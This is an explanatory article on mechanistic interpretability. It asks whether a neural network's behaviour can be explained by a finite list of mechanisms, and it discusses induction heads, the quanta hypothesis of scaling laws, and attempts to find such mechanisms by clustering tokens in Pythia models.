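# Explaining a neural network's behaviour by listing its mechanisms

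## What would it mean to explain a model by listing its mechanisms?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Some researchers hope to break a network into a finite list of mechanisms, so that they could explain what it does on any one input by naming the few mechanisms active on it. Here, a mechanism is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation and matters on some inputs but not others. With such a list, researchers could count a model's mechanisms, follow them through training, and check which ones produced a worrying output. Existing explanations are far less complete. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers may find one real pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it.

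### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long calculation on numbers. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Large language models have billions of them. The network's activations are the numbers the calculation produces along the way for a particular input. The calculation runs in stages, called layers, and a neuron is a single unit within a layer.

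A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the prediction loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running set of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it through two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head gives more or less weight to the other positions it can draw on (it "attends" to them) and copies information from the ones with the most weight. MLPs then transform the information at each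 position separately. The stream after any layer therefore equals the token's starting numbers plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. Barez and colleagues treat this sum as central to the field because it lets researchers ask what each component contributed. The contributions are not independent, because each component takes the stream as its input, so what it adds depends on what earlier components added.

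A feature is a property of the input that a model represents in its activations, often as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap slightly. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports an apparent case in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One layer has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car information across several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than having its own car neuron. This works as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. Superposition would explain why so many neurons respond to unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that it remains a hypothesis for large language models and that such neurons can arise without it.

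Ablation means removing or weakening part of a network to see whether the network's output changes. It is the standard way to test whether a part matters.

### Induction as an example

Suppose a text mentions someone called Marie Zeller, and some sentences later the name "Marie" appears again. A good language model will predict "Zeller", although it has never met this person before. The general pattern is that after "A B ... A" the model predicts "B". The mechanism behind it is induction, and Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how a pair of attention heads in different layers carries it out:

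1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of "Zeller" now holds a record that "Marie" preceded it.
2. In a later layer, another head at the second "Marie" compares the current token with those records. It finds the match at "Zeller", attends there, and raises the probability of "Zeller" as the next token.

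Doing this takes at least two layers, and two are enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the first "B" and the second "A" have no information in common at the start, so a head has nothing to match until an earlier layer has supplied the record. The same paper describes a two-layer, attention-only transformer with one head per layer that learned a version of the task from synthetic data.

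*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether larger models depend on induction heads by setting the output of every such head to zero while the models predicted artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It dropped sharply in a 3-billion-parameter model but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other, randomly chosen heads barely changed accuracy.

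That is good evidence that the heads are necessary for the task in the two smaller models. In the largest model, something else must also have contributed. The result is weaker evidence that the heads are sufficient. To test sufficiency, Barez and colleagues recommend the reverse experiment, in which researchers keep the chosen parts, replace all other activations with reference values, and measure how much of the behaviour survives.

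### Three claims inside one hope

Explaining a whole model by listing mechanisms such as induction depends on three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

A list of mechanisms can explain a network only if the network has separable parts, meaning that researchers can describe one part, and predict what happens when they remove it, without first describing everything else. Induction is a good candidate for such a part. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to self-repair, in which later components can partly make up for the loss of an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input. An ablation therefore measures the part together with the rest of the network's reaction to losing it, so a small effect may mean either that the part did little or that later components compensated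 for its loss.

This kind of explanation requires that only a few of the parts matter on any given input. Induction heads, for example, matter mainly when a text repeats itself. If every part mattered on every input, explaining a single output would require describing the entire network, and dividing it into parts would not have helped.

The same parts must also recur across inputs, so that one entry on the list helps explain many outputs. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found neurons that detect curves, and neurons in later layers use their outputs to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. We also have reason to expect reuse because networks handle inputs they never saw in training, and a network that stored a separate procedure for every training example would have none to apply to a new one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues,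 2025) traces much of the field to the hypothesis that the ability to handle new inputs comes from shared computation.

The list is short because the same mechanisms recur across behaviours. Suppose a network has ten mechanisms and uses three of them on each input. There are (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 possible sets of three, so a table of behaviours would need 120 rows, while the list needs ten entries. With 1,000 mechanisms used ten at a time, the table would need about 2.6 × 10²³ rows and the list 1,000 entries. If mechanisms did not recur, and each of the 120 behaviours had three of its own, the list would have 360 entries and be longer than the table.

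The list's ten entries can replace 120 rows only if a reader who knows what each mechanism does alone can work out what any three do together. If each set of three interacted in its own way, the reader would need 120 notes on interactions as well as the list.

### Counting mechanisms and following them over time

To count mechanisms, researchers need a rule for when two parts are the same mechanism. Even induction, one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models, has no such rule.

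*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives each attention head an induction score. The test feeds the model a random sequence of tokens, repeated once. At each token in the repeat, it records how much attention the head gives to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. The score is the average over 1,000 such sequences and lies between 0 and 1. Counting a model's induction heads requires choosing a cut-off score, and the count depends on that choice.

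It is also unclear what should count as one mechanism. Induction takes a pair of heads, so the natural entry might be the pair. If five later heads all rely on the same earlier head, those pairs could count as one entry or five. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 raise the same difficulty. Each detects the same curve at a different angle, and together they cover the full circle. A researcher could list them as one mechanism with an adjustable angle, or as one mechanism per angle. Neither choice is wrong, but two researchers who choose differently will report different totals for the same network. Olsson and colleagues conceded that their definition of induction heads had been vague, and that the name stood for "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together".

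To follow a mechanism over time, we also need a rule for when a changed part still counts as the same part. Training keeps changing the weights, so requiring the part to stay identical is too strict. Hu and colleagues cite studies of circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. In those studies, the algorithm that a circuit carried out stayed fairly constant across training and across model sizes, while the components carrying it out changed. Whether the mechanism persisted or was replaced by another therefore depends on whether we identify it by its algorithm or by its components. The better choice depends on the purpose. Someone forecasting what a model can do needs to know the algorithm, while an engineer who wants to remove the mechanism needs to know which attention heads currently carry it out.

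### How the idea developed

The comparison with chemistry dates from 2020, when Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They wrote that if the strongest form of the third claim were true, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers would fill in from model after model. If the claim was mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several vision networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal.

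A list of mechanisms for one model requires the same mechanisms to recur across that model's inputs. A periodic table of mechanisms for all models has a stronger requirement, which is that they also recur across networks that different people trained on different data. Researchers can study a single model without assuming this, but they need some version of the assumption to compare lists between models.

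In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah argued that the goal should be a list of parts. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand a network by going through its behaviour case by case. Programmers face the same problem when they reverse engineer a compiled program, and they solve it by reading the code, which is finite however many inputs the program accepts. A network's weights correspond to the code, and its activations correspond to the computer's memory. A programmer can make sense of memory only after dividing it into variables, each with its own meaning, so researchers must likewise divide activations into pieces they can understand separately.

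The essay leaves open what such a piece is. Olah wanted a definition that would include a car detector but exclude a "car and cat detector", which looks like an arbitrary mixture, and he found it hard to give one. The obvious definition, a property of the input that people can put into words, excludes any feature that humans do not understand.

Two later developments made the hope more specific. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta. From 2025, researchers also tried parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey and colleagues had argued for this approach on the grounds that the weights implement the mechanisms, while methods that divide activations find only a mechanism's inputs and outputs.

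### What belongs on the list, and whether there is one

Researchers still disagree on what a list of mechanisms should contain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Hu and colleagues list the candidates now in use, which range from single neurons through features and circuits to patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They advise researchers to treat the choice among them as a hypothesis to test.

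Part of the disagreement is about where to begin. Barez and colleagues define a mechanism by the behaviour it produces. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) supports that starting point, on the grounds that philosophical accounts of mechanism typically begin with a phenomenon that needs explaining. This approach is hard to reconcile with making a general list. A researcher who begins from one behaviour can stop when it is explained, but a researcher listing mechanisms to cover every input has to divide the network before choosing what to explain.

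A separate, long-running dispute is whether large models have clean mechanisms at all. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that many researchers took meaningful neurons almost for granted, while many others believed the reported examples were mistakes. Olah's team had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and concluded that the typical neuron was understandable, or, if it wasn't, that some other direction in the activations was.

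Five years later, Sharkey and colleagues reviewed the obvious ways to divide a network and found that none works well. Neurons and attention heads both tend to respond to several unrelated things, and whole layers are too coarse. In their view, how to carve a network "at its joints" remained a central unsolved problem. These findings count against any list of mechanisms that simply copies the network's architecture, but they don't settle whether a network has natural divisions. If it had clean mechanisms, each spread over many neurons, its neurons, heads and layers would look just as untidy as if it had none.

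## Why might a network's abilities come in countable pieces?

As language models grow, their average prediction loss falls smoothly enough to forecast. Some abilities appear more abruptly, with small and medium-sized models failing at a task that a larger one can do. To explain both patterns, Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network's abilities form a list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which it learns one at a time, each fully or not at all. On this account, the average loss looks smooth because it combines a very large number of small jumps.

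### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. The loss above that floor is the reducible loss, and it tends to follow a power law, in which multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor always divides the reducible loss by a fixed factor. Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory* that researchers have found such laws for images, video, text and mathematics, and across many network designs.

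The sudden abilities are more contested. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* that the sharpness of a jump may depend on how researchers measure success. Suppose a model passes a test only if it gets ten digits right in a row. At 80% accuracy per digit it passes about 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes about 60% of the time, so steady progress on individual digits looks like a sudden new ability. The quanta hypothesis therefore requires sudden drops in the loss itself, not just sudden jumps in a pass-or-fail score.

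### The hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible computational module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. They took the name from Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. Their hypothesis has three parts:

1. Many prediction problems break down into quanta, which a network either has or lacks. How well it performs depends on which ones it has.
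2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order. Well-trained networks learn them in that order, and a larger network gets further down the same sequence.
3. The use frequencies of the quanta, meaning the fractions of inputs on which each one helps, follow a power law.

To turn this into a formula, they made the simplifying assumptions that every quantum brings the same benefit each time the network uses it and that each prediction depends on at most one quantum. They call such predictions monogenic, after inherited traits that depend on a single gene.

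### From use frequencies to a loss curve

Rank the quanta from most to least used. The use frequency of the k-th is

p_k = k^-(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes all the frequencies add up to 1. With α = 0.34, the top quantum serves about 28% of inputs and the first ten together serve about 63%. The thousandth helps on roughly one input in 37,000.

Let b be the loss on an input whose quantum the network lacks, and a the loss once it has learned that quantum. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

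L(n) = a × (p_1 + … + p_n) + b × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Since the frequencies add up to 1, this is the same as

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The reducible loss is therefore proportional to the share of inputs that need a quantum the network doesn't have yet. An integral gives a good approximation to that sum. The integral of k^-(α+1) from n to infinity is n^-α / α, so

L(n) ≈ L_∞ + C n^-α

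with L_∞ = a and C = (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)). The exponent is α rather than α + 1 because the loss depends on all the missing quanta together, and their combined frequency shrinks more slowly than the frequency of any single one.

Halving the reducible loss means multiplying the number of quanta, n, by 2^(1/α), which is about 7.7 for α = 0.34. At that α, a network with 1,000 quanta lacks the one it needs on about 8% of inputs, and it must reach about 7,700 quanta to bring that down to 4%. The multiplier rises steeply as α gets smaller, reaching 1,024 at α = 0.1.

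The formula also explains the puzzle. Learning the thousandth quantum lowers the average loss by about 0.003% of b − a, too little to notice on a graph, but on the one input in 37,000 that requires it, the loss falls from b to a all at once.

Michaud and colleagues also tried a version in which quanta do not all bring equal benefits. Before the network learns a quantum, it predicts the relevant token using only how common that token is. Rare quanta then reduce the loss more per use, and the loss gains an extra term proportional to n^-α log n, but the curve is still close to a power law. The assumption that use frequencies follow a power law matters far more, because the power law in the loss comes directly from it. The hypothesis does not explain why use frequencies follow a power law, though there is a precedent in ordinary text, where the most common word occurs about twice as often as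 the second and about three times as often as the third.

### Parameters, data and training time

Developers choose the size of the network and the amount of data but don't directly choose n, the number of quanta, so the theory needs to link n to those two choices.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same amount of capacity, so a network with twice as many parameters holds twice as many quanta. The reducible loss then falls as N^-α, where N is the number of parameters. With α = 0.34, halving this loss takes 7.7 times as many parameters.

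For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. Among D examples, about D × p_k use quantum k. The last quantum the network can learn is the one for which D × p_n = τ. Because p_n is proportional to n^-(α+1), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and substituting this into the loss formula gives

L(D) − L_∞ ∝ D^-α/(α+1)

where the whole fraction α/(α+1) is the exponent. For α = 0.34 it is about 0.25, so halving the reducible loss takes about 15 times as much data. Data requirements grow faster than parameter requirements because the new quanta are rarer as well as more numerous. The 7,700th quantum is about 15 times rarer than the thousandth, and the training set has to be large enough to include τ examples of it.

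Training time follows the same law as data if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. Nam and colleagues added a law for compute, which they define as parameters multiplied by training time. Its exponent is α/(α+2) when developers balance the two optimally, so the halving in our example takes about 118 times as much compute (7.7 × 15.4).

These laws treat parameters and data as separate limits on n. But Michaud and colleagues concede that larger networks learn more efficiently, so developers can partly make up for a shortage of data by adding parameters.

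### An artificial task with known pieces

To check that the mechanism could work in a real network, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits. Exactly one of them is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. The other 100 are task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the network must report whether their sum is even or odd. If subtask 2 uses task bits 5, 40 and 77, and those bits are 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 2 and the answer is "even".

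Parity suits the purpose because finding some of the relevant bits doesn't help without the rest. A network that has found two of the three still has a 50% chance of being wrong. The task bits were random, but the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The rarest would appear less than once on average in a training set of 10,000 examples, and nearly 300 times in the largest set, of 5 million.

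The networks had a single hidden layer of between 10 and 500 neurons. Their average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps, but on any one subtask the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly. Networks with more neurons or more data solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The order was less regular when Michaud and colleagues varied network size than when they varied data. They suggest that a network's random starting weights affect which quanta it learns, and their data experiments all used the same starting seed.

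The theory predicted the exponents less well. For training steps, it predicted 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. This is partly because learning time was proportional to p_k^-0.81 rather than to 1/p_k, so rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. Using that figure in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35, so something else must have steepened the curve. Another likely cause is that these networks had only 500 subtasks to learn, whereas the derivation assumes an endless supply of rarer quanta. The loss falls faster than a power law as the subtasks run out. Hutter found the same effect when he used the word frequencies of a real text, which has a finite vocabulary.

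Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of α. The parameter exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. For small α, the data exponent was well above the prediction. They attribute the data result to stopping each run when its average test loss was lowest, which excluded some subtasks that the network would have learned later. When they included those subtasks, the number learned grew with D approximately as the theory predicts.

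The experiment shows that a network can learn separate skills in order of frequency and produce a smooth average. The researchers built this structure into the data, so the experiment cannot show that language has it.

### Why a skill might arrive all at once

Nam and colleagues pointed out that the original theory had no link to how networks train. To provide that link, they built a simplified model of the parity task that they could solve exactly. The model starts with a ready-made function for each skill that gives the right answer on that skill's inputs and zero on all others. It multiplies each function by two adjustable numbers, a_k and b_k, and adds up the results. Training only has to raise each product a_k × b_k to its target.

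The product imitates the two layers of a network, and it produces the jump. Training changes a_k at a rate proportional to b_k, and b_k at a rate proportional to a_k. While both are small, both change slowly. As each grows, the other changes faster, until the product levels off at its target. The time this takes is proportional to 1/p_k, so the model learns common skills first.

With one constant fitted to the first of five skills, the model predicted when a two-layer network would learn the other four as training time, data or network size increased.

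In this model, "learned or not learned" is an approximation, because a skill's strength rises steeply but continuously. A skill that starts at a thousandth of its final strength takes almost twice as long to reach 90% of that strength as to reach 10%. The model also assumes that the skills are separate. It explains why separate skills would arrive in jumps, but it doesn't establish whether a network trained on ordinary data has any.

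### The same curve without skills

Hutter had derived the same law for data two years before Michaud and colleagues, from a learner that has no skills in any ordinary sense. It memorises. Each example is a single item with a label, such as a word and its category. The learner stores every pair it sees, recalls the label when an item comes up again, and makes an error on anything new. If item i has frequency θ_i, the chance of an error after n examples is the sum over all items of

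θ_i × (1 − θ_i)^n

which is the chance that item i comes up next, multiplied by the chance that it has not come up before. When the frequencies follow a power law with exponent α + 1, the error falls as n^-α/(α+1), where α/(α+1) is again the whole exponent. This matches the quanta model's data law, with one example in place of the threshold τ.

Hutter started from the observation that simple models with a fixed number of parameters typically give exponents of 1/2 or 1, while researchers measure smaller exponents in large networks. He conjectured that only data of unbounded complexity could produce these smaller exponents. But an endless list of items is not enough, because if item frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, much faster than in most experiments. Small exponents require a long tail of rare items that together still contribute substantially to the error.

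He called his model "admittedly totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", since it cannot generalise to anything it hasn't seen. A lookup table like this can produce the same scaling curve as a set of reusable skills, but only the skills would give interpretability researchers a short list of mechanisms. This makes it hard to infer mechanisms from scaling laws.

A power law doesn't require discrete pieces. Hutter also describes a learner that approximates a smooth function by dividing a d-dimensional input space into a grid. With m cells, the error falls as m^(-1/d), and nothing in the process resembles a skill. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines this kind of explanation with quanta in one theoretical model, so the two may be compatible.

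Discrete pieces do not guarantee a power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes data generated by rules nested inside other rules. Once a learner has worked out the first hidden level, the rest becomes easier, and the error falls along a single S-shaped curve.

### Modes learned in order

Another theory with an ordered list comes from kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. Extremely wide neural networks, set up in a particular way, are mathematically equivalent to it. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, split the error of kernel regression into a sum over modes. Modes are fixed patterns across the space of inputs that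 add up to the function being learned, as pure tones add up to a sound.

Each mode has a number called an eigenvalue, and an extra training example removes a larger percentage of the error in modes with larger eigenvalues. Learning can therefore happen in stages. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in a large number of dimensions d, about d² training examples are enough to learn the constant and linear modes. The learner has then partly learned the quadratic modes and made no progress on more complicated ones. Experiments with wide networks on artificial data and images of handwritten digits agreed well with the theory.

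Like quanta, modes come in an order and their errors sum to the total error, but they would make a poor list of mechanisms. The kernel and the data determine them before training starts, and on the sphere each one contributes to almost every input, so you can't pick out the few that matter for one output. They also affect one another. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) proves that raising one mode's eigenvalue, with the others fixed, never improves the learning of any other mode and may worsen it. In the quanta model, learning one quantum affects the others only by using up capacity.

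Modes have the advantage of an exact definition. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) gives a method for estimating a kernel's modes and eigenvalues from the statistics of the data, although the estimates are worse for kernels under which only very close inputs are similar. Michaud and colleagues offer no comparable way to predict the thousandth quantum of English text.

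### What the list would give interpretability

If the quanta hypothesis is true, each entry on the list has a function, a frequency of use and a scale at which networks learn it. The frequency determines the scale. If a skill helps on one input in 37,000 and a network needs 100 such inputs to learn it, the training set must contain about 3.7 million inputs. Someone who could estimate how often a missing skill would help with prediction could forecast the scale at which networks will learn it.

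Michaud and colleagues conclude that understanding a network would reduce to listing its quanta. Researchers might then translate each quantum into something like computer code. A larger model would have all the quanta of a smaller one plus some rarer ones, so work on the smaller model would carry over, though a complete analysis of the larger one might take more effort. However, the quanta are ordered by how useful they are for prediction, so a skill that rarely helps to predict text would be far down the list even if it was the one a safety researcher most wanted to find.

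A list of quanta may also not be a list of mechanisms. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as a module, but their derivation uses only how often each quantum helps and by how much. It would work equally well if every skill were spread across the whole network and removing one damaged the others. Even a perfect match with measured scaling laws would therefore be evidence that abilities are countable, but not that the network has a separable part for each one.

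The derivation also treats quanta as independent, although some skills probably build on others. Michaud and colleagues considered their riskiest assumption to be that everything a network learns is discrete. Large language models usually seem to improve gradually, and the researchers accepted that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

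## Do language models show such pieces?

In the parity experiment, Michaud and colleagues built the separate skills into the data. Ordinary text has no labelled subtasks, so they looked for signs of quanta in Pythia, a family of transformers that EleutherAI trained at several sizes on the same text. They tracked how the loss on single tokens changes as the models grow, and they tried to sort tokens by the skill a model uses to predict them. The loss on some tokens changes as the theory predicts, but most tokens fit the theory only if we assume that several quanta contribute to each prediction.

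### Loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other documents. The models had learned from about 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from the network's internal numbers. Across the six smallest models, the average loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. That estimate leaves out the largest model, which did not fit the trend.

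In the simplest version of the theory, every token has one of two losses, a higher one before the network learns the relevant quantum and a lower one afterwards. A graph of how often each loss occurs would then have two peaks, but the Pythia graph does not. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but those tokens contributed little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, so the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000.

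On some tokens, the loss stayed high in the smaller models and dropped at one particular size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call predictions that improve at several sizes polygenic, since the hypothesis can explain them only if several quanta help with the same token. For example, after "the patient was given 20 mg of" in a medical report, a model could predict the next token better if it had learned that a drug name comes next, which drugs exist, and how to connect the drug to an illness mentioned earlier. If models learned these at three different sizes, the loss on that token would fall in three steps.

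This explanation is almost too flexible. A sharp drop counts as evidence for the theory, but a gradual curve does not count against it, because any falling curve can be written as a sum of small steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that the labels "monogenic" and "polygenic" already assume the hypothesis. They also noted that a larger model might learn something entirely different, rather than just adding quanta to those of a smaller one.

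The polygenic label would mean more if someone could name the quanta behind a gradual curve in advance and predict its steps. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, did this for an artificial task. Each of 32 subtasks combined its own parity with a parity shared by all of them, and the answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. A network that has learned neither parity can at best give 1 a probability of three-quarters, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. Once it learns the subtask's own parity, it can determine the answer on half the inputs but must guess on the other half, for an average loss of 0.5 bits. On the subtask they highlight, the loss levelled off near 0.5 bits, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared parity. Nobody can yet do the same calculation for a token of English, because the skills needed to predict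 it are unknown.

### Sorting tokens by their gradients

To find quanta in a real model, Michaud and colleagues used gradients. The gradient of the loss on one token is a list with an entry for every weight, giving how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. If a model uses the same module to predict two tokens, the weights in that module should have similar entries in both lists. The procedure had four steps:

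1. They took the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters in total, and chose 10,000 tokens from the Pile to which it gave a probability above about 90%. A model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it, and they expected easy tokens to be monogenic more often.
2. For each token, they computed the gradient with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers.
3. They scaled every gradient to length 1 and compared all pairs, about 50 million of them, by cosine similarity. This number, c, is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. They converted it to 1 − arccos(c)/π, which runs from 0 to 1.
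4. They gave these similarities to a standard algorithm, spectral clustering, which sorted the tokens into 400 groups with high similarity inside each group and low similarity between groups.

Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numbered sequence, so the tokens were different numbers but the rule was the same. Another contained line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, which a model can predict only if it has some record of the current line's length. Most groups involved a single token, though usually for a recognisable reason and not just because the output was the same. Other groups had no clear theme.

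They also tried the method on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. One group contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained commas after openings such as "One day". A more interesting group involved choosing the right noun from those already mentioned in the story.

The choice of tokens limits what we can learn from these groups. Michaud and colleagues removed tokens that the model could predict by induction, here copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, partly because such tokens were very common and partly because the method had trouble grouping them together in early trials. The model also already predicted the remaining tokens well, whereas the average loss comes mainly from tokens it predicts badly.

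Each token could also belong to only one group. This amounts to assuming that every prediction is monogenic, which Michaud and colleagues considered unrealistic. A group is a set of examples of a behaviour, so it gives researchers something to investigate but doesn't identify the part of the network responsible.

### Do the group sizes match the theory?

If the frequencies with which quanta are used follow a power law, the sizes of the groups should too. With an exponent of 0.083 for parameters, the theory predicts that group size plotted against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with different numbers of groups, plotted the resulting curves together and measured the slope of their outer edge. It was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000.

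Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, which makes this a weak test. A range of 0.2 on either side of −1.24 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss takes about five times as many quanta at α = 0.44, and more than 30 million times as many at α = 0.04. They also ran the method on a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where they had set the true slope to −1.4, and it returned about −1.1.

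The predicted slope is also uncertain. The exponent of 0.083 describes how the whole average loss falls, but the theory concerns only the reducible loss. Researchers who subtract an estimate of the irreducible loss get much larger exponents. One such estimate gives α = 0.35 and so a predicted slope of −1.35. The measured slope of −1.24 is about as compatible with that as with the prediction from 0.083.

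### Other ways of grouping tokens

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues later started from gradient clusters of tokens and looked for the circuits behind them. They built these circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The circuits describe what happens inside the model, which the clusters do not, but a cluster that mixes two skills would lead researchers to look for one circuit where there are two.

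Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens by a different signal, called susceptibility. They vary a trained model's weights randomly around their final values and record which attention heads' fluctuations go together with changes in the loss on a given token. For a head C and a token y that follows a context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

where w stands for the varied weights, φ_C is a quantity measured on that head, ℓ_xy is the loss on the token and L is the average loss. Each token gets one such number per head. Tokens with similar sets of numbers are ones to which the model's parts respond in similar ways, so Gordon and colleagues take them to involve similar computation.

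Researchers linked each of 780,000 tokens in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to its nearest neighbours, then searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out. They found 510. The groups separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk used for multiplication and one used to mark italics. They also bring different tokens together, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In a random sample of 30 groups, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their members.

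Of the 510 groups, 259 matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A match meant the feature was unusually active on the group's tokens and much less active on tokens from other groups. Two methods that use different signals therefore found some of the same structure. But Gordon and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact rate, because several autoencoder features are usually active on a token, while their method puts each token in at most one group.

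The 510 groups also don't cover all the text. Most tokens sit in a dense central mass, and the algorithm rejects pieces of it as poorly separated until it reaches more distinct groups at the edges. This is a sensible way to find clear examples, but it doesn't show whether each token in the middle involves several mechanisms or no clean ones at all.

Results from larger models fit the quanta hypothesis less well. The groups from the 14-million-parameter model stayed fairly compact in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, as we would expect if larger models keep the skills of smaller ones. But when Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 groups in each, although the theory predicts more quanta. They suggest that the method may work less well at that scale, because distances become noisier and the random variation is harder to carry out with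 more weights. The groups might also blur into each other if a larger model responds to more patterns.

Susceptibility has had some success with induction, unlike gradient clustering. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced susceptibility in an attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters, and used it to connect repeated patterns in the text to the heads that carry out induction.

### Several skills behind one token

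In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) directly studied polygenic tokens, which benefit from several skills. They reasoned that the loss curve of such a token mixes several drops, and that separating those drops requires splitting the loss itself.

Training moves a model's weights a short distance at each step. The resulting change in the loss on one token is approximately the token's gradient multiplied, entry by entry, by that movement and added up. The movement can also be split into perpendicular directions in the space of weights. If g is the gradient, Δ the movement and b a direction of length 1, then that direction contributes about

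(g · b) × (Δ · b)

to the change. Kangaslahti and colleagues added a correction for curvature and chose directions along which the loss curved most sharply at various points in training. They then grouped tokens separately for each direction, so one token could belong to many groups.

They first trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit being predicted, but not the skill of carrying a 1 to the next column. In the best group for that skill, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. Grouping by direction produced a group in which 97% did. About 36% of the groups found by direction improved suddenly after the ordinary loss had levelled off, compared with none of those based on the ordinary loss.

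They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one such group, the model predicted "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The split curves sometimes changed abruptly while the ordinary loss was smooth.

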